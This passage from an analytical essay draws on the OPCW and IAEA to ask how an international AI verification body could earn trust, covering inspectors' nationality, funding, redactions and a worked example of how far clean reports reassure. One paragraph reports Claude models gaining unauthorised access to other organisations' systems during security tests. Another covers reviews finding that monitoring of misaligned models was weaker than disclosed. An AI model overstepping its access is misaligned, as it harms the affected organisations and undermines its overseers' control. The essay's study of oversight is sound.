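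The dispute over Douma, a town near Damascus, began before that vote. On 7 April 2018 an attack there killed dozens of people. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites a week later, before the inspectors had reached the scene. In March 2019 the fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. It described two gas cylinders that had apparently fallen through or onto roofs. Only Syrian government forces and their allies had aircraft there, so the cylinder evidence pointed to the government, though the mission could not say so.

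Two months later an internal assessment leaked in which Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, concluded that someone had more probably placed the cylinders by hand. That would mean opponents of the government had staged the scene. In November 2019 WikiLeaks published an email in which another inspector complained that managers had distorted the team's findings in an early draft report. Russia invited Henderson to address members of the Security Council in January 2020, and he repeated his criticism by video. José Bustani, the OPCW's first director general, whom the United States had forced out in 2002, also wanted the organisation to hear the dissenters.

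The director general at the time, Fernando Arias, said that Henderson had played only a minor part in the investigation and that the other inspector had left before most of the analysis. Independent engineers from three countries had supported the official findings. Arias also said that the mission had left out Henderson's assessment because it concerned who was responsible, which was outside the mission's mandate, and that the mission had passed the assessment to the new team.

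That explanation may well be true, but the mission chose a poor way to keep people's trust when it published the evidence that implied an air attack and withheld an assessment that implied the opposite. A short annex giving the dissenting argument and the reasons for rejecting it would have left critics less to reveal. After examining and rejecting the staging theory, the new team concluded in January 2023 that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people whom the team could name.

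The leaks do not seem to have turned many governments against the OPCW. In April 2021 its members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights. Fewer states voted against the suspension than had opposed the new power in 2018. Votes are an imperfect measure of belief, since governments also vote with their allies, and some of the abstentions may reflect doubt. There seem to be no polls about the OPCW, in Syria or elsewhere.

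Syria's own position changed when rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Within two months Arias was in Damascus to meet the new leaders, who promised to help find and destroy any remaining chemical weapons. The OPCW's director, powers and findings about Syria had not changed, but those findings now incriminated the new leaders' enemy rather than the government in power.

### Fukushima: one finding, three publics

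The 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant left its owner, Tepco, with more than a million tonnes of contaminated water. Treatment removes most of the radioactive substances but not tritium, a form of hydrogen. Japan decided in 2021 to dilute the water and release it into the Pacific over several decades, and asked the IAEA to review the plan. The agency was only an adviser and had no power to stop the release.

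The IAEA's task force on the release of treated water from Fukushima included experts from 11 countries, among them China, South Korea and Russia. The agency compared Tepco's measurements with results from its own laboratories and from others in France, Switzerland, the United States and South Korea. On 4 July 2023 it concluded that the plan met international safety standards and would have a negligible effect on people and the environment. It added that it was neither recommending nor endorsing the release, which was Japan's decision. The release began on 24 August.

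China banned all Japanese seafood the same day. Its government had argued that Japan asked the agency to assess only the sea release, not alternatives such as longer storage. This was a fair point about the mandate, because finding one option safe doesn't show that it is the best. The Chinese member of the task force, Liu Senlin, told state media that the agency had published hastily, without consulting the experts again after they commented on a draft. Grossi acknowledged that one or two experts might have had concerns, but said nobody had raised any with him about the final text.

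South Korea's conservative government accepted the finding, but most of the public already opposed the release. In a joint poll by the newspapers Hankook Ilbo and Yomiuri Shimbun in May 2023, 84% of South Koreans opposed it, while 60% of Japanese supported it and 30% opposed it. In late June, 78% of South Koreans told Gallup Korea they worried about contamination of the sea and seafood. When Grossi flew to Seoul after publishing the report, protesters met him at the airport, and opposition members of parliament told him the report was biased towards Japan.

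In Japan, an August poll by the Asahi Shimbun newspaper found 53% in favour of the release and 41% opposed. In a poll by the news agency Kyodo, about four in five said the government had not explained it well enough. In China, a survey for the Japanese think tank Genron NPO in the weeks around the start of the release found just under half of respondents worried about it.

These polls measure opinions of the release, not trust in the agency, and their wording differed. Still, South Koreans seem to have been more worried than the Chinese, although South Korea's government was reassuring its public and China's was condemning Japan. This fits poorly with the view that people take their opinions from their governments. However, South Korea's opposition was free to campaign and many voters distrusted the president, so they may have followed other politicians. Distance and memories of Japanese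 colonial rule may also matter.

Staffing explains little of the distrust. South Korea's public stayed unconvinced even though the country had an expert on the task force and a laboratory checking samples. Critics suggested that Japan had influence because it helps to fund the agency, but China pays a larger share of the regular budget than Japan does.

China changed its position only when it could take its own samples. In September 2024 it agreed with Japan on wider monitoring under the IAEA that would let Chinese experts collect water themselves. After several rounds of tests, it reopened its market in June 2025 to seafood from most Japanese regions. This fits the view that rivals trust evidence they have gathered themselves. But in November 2025, during a quarrel over the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan, China stopped the imports again, although the water was much the same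 as in June. Independent samples gave China a respectable reason to compromise when it wanted one, but they could not stop it from abandoning the compromise.

### Staff, conduct or verdict

The inspectors' conclusions, rather than any change in the inspectors, best explain how governments responded to them. Iran dropped the Cairo agreement on the day of a hostile vote, Syria's new rulers welcomed an organisation that the old ones had called a Western tool, and American leaders dismissed inspectors who found nothing in Iraq. China responded in both ways to the same agency, criticising the IAEA's experts over Fukushima but defending technical inspection against political interference over Iran.

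Staff and conduct still matter. Han and Li's experiment kept the court's verdict against the United States constant, and including a Chinese judge still reduced support for the court. People who dislike a verdict look for a reason to reject it, and a body's staff or behaviour may supply one. Governments with less at stake then have to decide whether the reason is sound. UNSCOM's critics could point to a real scandal, and the Security Council replaced the commission. The OPCW's critics could point to two dissenting inspectors and a badly explained omission, but most members kept supporting the organisation. At the IAEA, votes against Iran rose from 19 in June 2025 to 23 in September 2026, despite Iran's charges of bias.

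This comparison has two limits. UNSCOM's opponents included three permanent members of the Security Council, whereas Russia had no veto at the OPCW, so voting rules may explain the different outcomes just as well as the quality of the evidence does. The comparison also relies on governments' reactions. Apart from American polling in 2002 and 2003, hardly anyone asked the public directly whether it believed the inspectors.

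Iran's case also suggests that a favourable verdict may not be enough to get inspectors in. In October 2026 Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged nuclear sites, which supported Iran's position, yet Iran still kept his inspectors out. Its conditions concerned the war and the United States, not the agency's staff or methods. A list of what survived the bombing would also help anyone planning to bomb again, and President Trump was openly considering new strikes that September. UNMOVIC could change who paid its inspectors, and the OPCW could have published its engineer's dissent, but the IAEA cannot promise Iran that no member state will use its inspectors' findings to choose targets.

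## How far these lessons apply to AI, and which design choices follow

AI inspectors would share one of the IAEA's problems with Iran, because a list of data centres could also be used to choose targets. Their work would differ in most other ways from that of peacekeepers and nuclear inspectors, so some lessons from those cases apply to only part of the AI inspectors' audience.

### What would be different about AI

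The finding that patrols raise support for peacekeepers has no direct counterpart in AI, because the public would see the inspectors' reports but not their work. Results would also be hard to see. Villagers know whether their village was attacked, but a hidden training run may not affect a citizen's daily life, and a body that prevented a disaster would look much like one that had no disaster to prevent. Leidorf-Tidå and König's *Designing for trust* starts from the premise that most citizens lack both the expertise and the information to judge an AI system. Their trust in AI may then depend on what they think of the regulator.

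It's also unclear who would count as "local". Residents near a data centre live closest to the inspectors' work, but a dangerous model threatens them no more than anyone else. The company's staff are the nearest equivalent of villagers who watch a patrol, because they would deal with inspectors face to face. If Khadka and Gelot are right about conduct, the inspectors' behaviour would matter most to these staff, including the engineers who decide whether to volunteer what they know. A model's users live all over the world and would hear about inspectors from the news, so surveys on leaders' influence are probably a better guide to their views than any evidence from Mali.

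Inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with the books, but a model's behaviour is much harder to measure. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic warned that scores can change with the order of the answer options, or with whether a question is multiple-choice. A model that handles a user's first message well may respond badly by the fifth. Scores also depend on what a test counts. A model that refused every question about suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail to help anyone in a crisis.

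Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also note that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Yearly conclusions like the IAEA's would therefore be too infrequent for AI.

Inspectors could measure computing chips precisely, but they could measure dangerous behaviour only roughly. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed an agency that would use computing power as a stand-in for risk, since governments often learn what a model can do only after a company has trained it. He accepted that big improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for this approach, and the computing power needed for a given ability has been falling quickly.

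Secrecy would make an AI verifier's findings harder to check. The IAEA could compare its measurements of Fukushima's water with those of laboratories in several countries, but nobody can repeat a test on an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access. Brundage and colleagues think that companies keep many safety details confidential for good reasons. Most people would therefore have to rely on a summary of the findings.

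### How much a clean report can reassure

An invented example shows how that affects trust. A citizen thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer has broken the rules. An honest inspectorate never raises a false alarm and detects half of all violations. A captured inspectorate, which the developer or its government secretly controls, always reports compliance. The inspectorate now reports that it found no violations.

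If the citizen is sure that the body is honest, a clean report can come about in two ways. There was a violation and the inspectors missed it (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10), or there was no violation (0.8). The remaining suspicion is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.80) = 11.1%

With better equipment that detects 90% of violations, it falls to

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.80) = 2.4%

Now suppose the citizen gives even odds that the body is captured. At 50% detection, a violation goes unreported with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the remaining suspicion is

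(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.80) = 0.15 / 0.95 = 15.8%

At 90% detection, a violation goes unreported with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, which gives

0.11 / (0.11 + 0.80) = 12.1%

The same equipment lowers the first citizen's suspicion by almost nine points and the second's by fewer than four. The table also includes a citizen who thinks capture is unlikely but possible, and a body that never misses a violation.

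| Share of violations detected | Sure the body is honest | 10% chance of capture | 50% chance of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.1% | 12.1% | 15.8% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 4.5% | 12.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 2.4% | 11.1% |

Reassurance depends on the chance that the body both finds a violation and reports it, which is the detection rate multiplied by the chance that the body is honest. The most suspicious citizen, who sees even odds of capture, is therefore no more reassured by a body with perfect detection than by a certainly honest one that misses half of all violations. If the detection rate and the chance of capture both start at 50%, cutting the chance of capture to 10% reassures exactly as much as raising detection to 90%.

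A clean report also makes this citizen slightly more suspicious of the inspectors. At 90% detection, the citizen's estimate of the chance that the body is captured rises from 50% to 55% (0.5 / 0.91), because a captured body is more likely to issue a clean report. In this example, a report of a violation would show that the body was not captured. In practice, a captured body could announce a small violation to hide a large one, and some people fear inspectors who invent violations more than inspectors who hide them.

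### The auditors already at work

Private auditors have started doing some of this, at the companies' invitation. The best-known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside companies, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. In May 2026 METR (2026) also published its view that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

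Preparing for an outside check can uncover incidents that a developer's own search missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did. In August, while putting together transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. No human team could read that many, so an inspectorate would need to use AI, and its critics would ask whose AI it was using.

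METR's review of 20 October shows that withheld evidence can change how reviewers judge a developer's safeguards. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the company's internal version of its August report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

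Two weeks later, secrecy affected readers more directly. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and let it interview researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers can see that METR and Anthropic disagree, but they can't judge for themselves who is right.

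There are also few auditors. By October, Anthropic had given METR researchers employee-level access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, and expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, estimated that a public body auditing advanced AI in a single jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff, though they called this a rough first estimate.

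### Where the inspectors come from

Recruiting from countries without frontier developers would remove two motives for cheating. *AI needs trust*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that a verifier whose home country has AI laboratories might go easy on them or use an inspection to spy on rivals' methods. Survey results also support recruiting this way. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that across 25 countries, a median of 37% of adults trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 27% trusted China, compared with 53% for the EU. Respondents were judging governments rather than individual inspectors, but the experiment with a Chinese judge suggests that feelings about a rival country carry over to its citizens.

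Choosing inspectors for their independence would reduce their expertise, because many of the people who know how to train a frontier model work for the companies being inspected. UNMOVIC had the same problem when it stopped borrowing experts from governments. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving between industry and auditing in either direction. That is sensible, but the field will have changed substantially by the time an engineer has waited two years. Citizens of third countries are not automatically neutral either. The Lowy Institute's commentary concedes that Beijing would be unlikely to see Australia, an American ally, as neutral.

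American and Chinese inspectors could collect the evidence together, each watching the other, while analysts from other countries write the finding. Both governments would take part, but neither would decide the finding. The two could still obstruct each other on site, and the analysts would depend on evidence they had not gathered. Even so, this seems better than excluding the two countries that have most of the experts and the most reason to object.

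Critics object to inspectors' affiliations as well as their nationality. Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, attacked METR over its staff's links to effective altruism, a movement with ties to several people at Anthropic. Such links don't show that a review is biased, and METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic more than once. But an inspectorate that hired mainly from one circle of AI safety researchers would be open to the same attack, so it should also recruit people with experience of other kinds of inspection, such as bank examiners.

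### Who pays

METR says it takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models for testing. In September 2026 a writer on Substack still accused it of a conflict of interest, because foundations that support METR draw on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had held a stake in Anthropic. The post drew nearly five million views. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without verifying it, and quoted Moskovitz's reply that the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit.

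Each source of funding raises its own suspicion. An auditor paid by its client has a reason to please that client, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and use standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Governments that fund a body can threaten to withdraw the money, and South Korean critics of the IAEA's Fukushima report pointed to Japan's contributions to the agency. Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees for national bodies.

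An international body could combine members' dues with a compulsory levy on developers, set by a formula several years ahead. Developers would then pay for inspections without choosing the inspectors or the amount, much as Iraq's oil revenue paid for UNMOVIC. But governments would have to collect the levy, and the United States would probably refuse. The body would then depend on dues from countries with few developers, which would reduce conflicts of interest but probably not raise enough to employ hundreds of specialists.

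### How much to promise

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. They also want them to examine the whole company, because a model that never reaches customers can still do damage. A treaty body with this mandate would cover what worries people. But it would promise far more than it could check, and disappointed hopes did much harm to the missions in Mali and Congo.

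At the first of their four AI Assurance Levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, the proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. A verification body exists largely to catch developers who lie, so current auditing falls well short of what it needs.

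This favours a modest start, in which inspectors could begin with declared computing sites, where physical checks already work, and with incident reports, which they can compare with existing logs. The people who deal most closely with regulators seem to trust them more when they perform reliably. *What drives trust in regulatory agencies* describes an experiment in which politicians, officials and business representatives read about an agency that was either national or European and performed either well or badly. Performance explained their trust better than whether the agency was national. However, the experiment told participants how the agency had performed, and a new AI body would have no record to report.

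The objection to a narrow mandate is that the body would look useless when something outside that mandate went wrong. If it counted chips while another company's AI agents hacked into a hospital's computers, few people would care that hospitals were not part of its remit. The body could limit the damage to its reputation by stating the assurance level beside each finding, listing what it had not examined, and having a procedure for adding tasks once the methods for verifying them work.

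Belfield proposes a wider mandate, modelled on the IAEA's, in which the agency would promote AI research and share the benefits as well as police the rules. Only countries that complied could import the most advanced chips. This would give countries without developers a reason to join. But an agency that promotes a technology has an interest in reporting good news about it, and citizens who already suspect capture would notice. Sharing benefits through a separate organisation would avoid this conflict of interest but weaken the link between compliance and reward.

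### Tips from intelligence services

An inspectorate would miss most of the smaller hidden sites if it refused intelligence from governments, but accepting that intelligence would risk discrediting the inspectorate, as happened with UNSCOM. Governments can use inspectors to collect secrets and can also feed them accusations.

The earlier arithmetic can be turned round to show what a suspicion of false accusations does. Take a citizen of the accused country who again puts the chance of a violation at 20%. This citizen gives even odds that the body is honest and detects 90% of violations, or that it serves a rival and always reports one. After an accusation, the citizen's belief in a violation is

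0.2 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) / [0.2 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) + 0.8 × 0.5] = 0.19 / 0.59 = 32%

Someone sure of the body's honesty would be certain that the accused developer committed the violation, but someone who doubts the body's honesty still thinks the developer is probably innocent, even though the inspectors are good at their job.

A one-way rule would help against spying. Governments could pass tips to the inspectorate but would get back only the findings that every member receives. A government could still learn something by seeing which tips lead to a visit. To guard against false accusations, the inspectorate could refuse to publish a finding without evidence of its own, such as commercial satellite images, a visit or an interview. Some real violations would then go unreported for lack of a second source, but that seems acceptable because third countries could believe the accusations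 it does publish.

The verification body could also publish how many tips each government had sent. The numbers would look lopsided, because few countries have good satellites and most tips would concern the sender's rivals. But critics would work that out anyway, and the count would at least show how often inspectors had investigated a tip and found nothing.

### What to publish

Companies have a serious argument for secrecy. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's November assessment by saying that details of what was speeding up the company's work would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That would worsen the danger METR was warning about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

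Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full audit to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. METR also states whether a company used its right to redact and whether any conclusion depended on the redacted material. In November, it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can use these disclosures to judge roughly how much they must take on trust.

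An international body should copy these disclosures but not the terms behind some of them. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review, but asked for only minor changes. If companies can block reviews, though, the published ones may be the favourable ones, and the absence of bad news means little. Inspectors could instead give a company a fixed period to correct errors and ask for redactions, and a panel outside both organisations could settle disputes. The body should always publish its verdict and, as the dispute over Douma showed, a summary of any inspector's dissent.

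Reports also need to expire. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the assumptions it rests on and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. Otherwise, a company could quote a clean report about a model it had since changed.

Cheerful language is unlikely to build trust in a body that verifies AI developers' compliance. CORDIS's *Public Trust in Contemporary Europe* describes preliminary results from experiments on EU competition policy, in which the way regulators framed a message did not significantly change trust, and positive emotional language may have made messages less credible. Carnegie Council's *If “trust is a must,” three practical things that AI regulators need* recommends that named officials appear in public and talk about what is and isn't working. It also notes that Britain's two most trusted regulators, which oversee food and fertility treatment, have the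 most accessible websites. The websites may not be the cause of that trust, because an agency with a good record has less reason to be obscure. But plain reports and a recognisable chief inspector are cheap, and they would help the public judge the body's conduct.

### Complaints and compensation

Haiti's cholera victims had nowhere to take their claims, and people harmed by AI inspectors could be in the same position. Inspectors might leak a model or reveal a whistleblower's name. They might also wrongly accuse a company, which could reduce its value by billions, or wrongly clear a dangerous system that people then rely on.

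Opening the inspectorate to ordinary lawsuits would create a different problem, because the companies under inspection can afford to litigate for years, and inspectors who feared a claim might avoid unwelcome findings. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, designed so that someone is always liable. For an international body, the equivalent would be immunity from national courts together with a standing claims panel. The panel would need its own judges, a fund set up before anything goes wrong, and deadlines. A complaint should not suspend an inspection, because companies would then file complaints to cause delay.

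Some complaints would be about the quality of inspections rather than harm. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the accounting firms of American public companies. An international version could re-examine a sample of closed inspections and publish the error rate. That would supply the missing evidence about performance, but early numbers could be embarrassing, and in one experiment people lost confidence in organisations that admitted their failings. If the errors aren't published, however, a leak could reveal them instead.

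Residents and users need an easier way to raise concerns than a claims panel. They could report an incident or a worry and be told what the inspectors did about it. The inspectorate would have to pass complaints about a data centre's water or electricity use to local authorities, and it should say so at the start.

### Seats for countries without AI developers

Countries without frontier developers have less to hide and would depend most on the inspectors' findings, which is an argument for giving these countries seats on the board. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from a programme led jointly by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, calls for a UN-centred system open to countries at every level of development. Public opinion offers some support, since Americans and Germans preferred hypothetical organisations in which citizens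 had a say to those run only by powerful countries.

The frontier states would object that governments with nothing to inspect could outvote those that bear the costs and risks. A large board may also leak more, and a consensus rule would let any member block every decision. According to a Lowy Institute commentary, a single state could block the nuclear test-ban talks this way in 1996, until Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly. That move produced a treaty and a monitoring network, and Australia now hosts 21 of the network's stations. But the treaty has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. A majority can therefore create an inspectorate but cannot make the leading powers accept it.

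Countries without AI developers could have a seat on the body without gaining access to secrets. They could vote on its budget, director and general inspection rules, while technical staff reached individual findings without a vote. These countries could also send observers to inspections to see whether inspectors treated American and Chinese sites alike. This would give them more influence over the body's fairness than over its verdicts, which makes sense because they are better placed to judge its fairness.

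How the public would react to such a board is still largely a guess. Rozas and Pérez-Durán, in *Which Agency to Regulate AI?*, come closest to testing it. They asked a representative sample of 1,200 people in Spain to judge invented versions of an EU agency for AI. The versions varied in how the management board and ethics review committee represented member states, which stakeholder groups took part, and whether the agency's decisions were binding. The published abstract gives no results. Even if it did, Spain already shares courts and regulators with other EU members, and Spaniards who accept a Portuguese or Polish vote might feel differently about an American or Chinese one. Repeating the experiment in the United States, China and a few countries without AI developers, with rival powers on some of the invented boards, would show whether giving smaller countries a seat gains more trust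 in those countries than it loses among Americans and Chinese.
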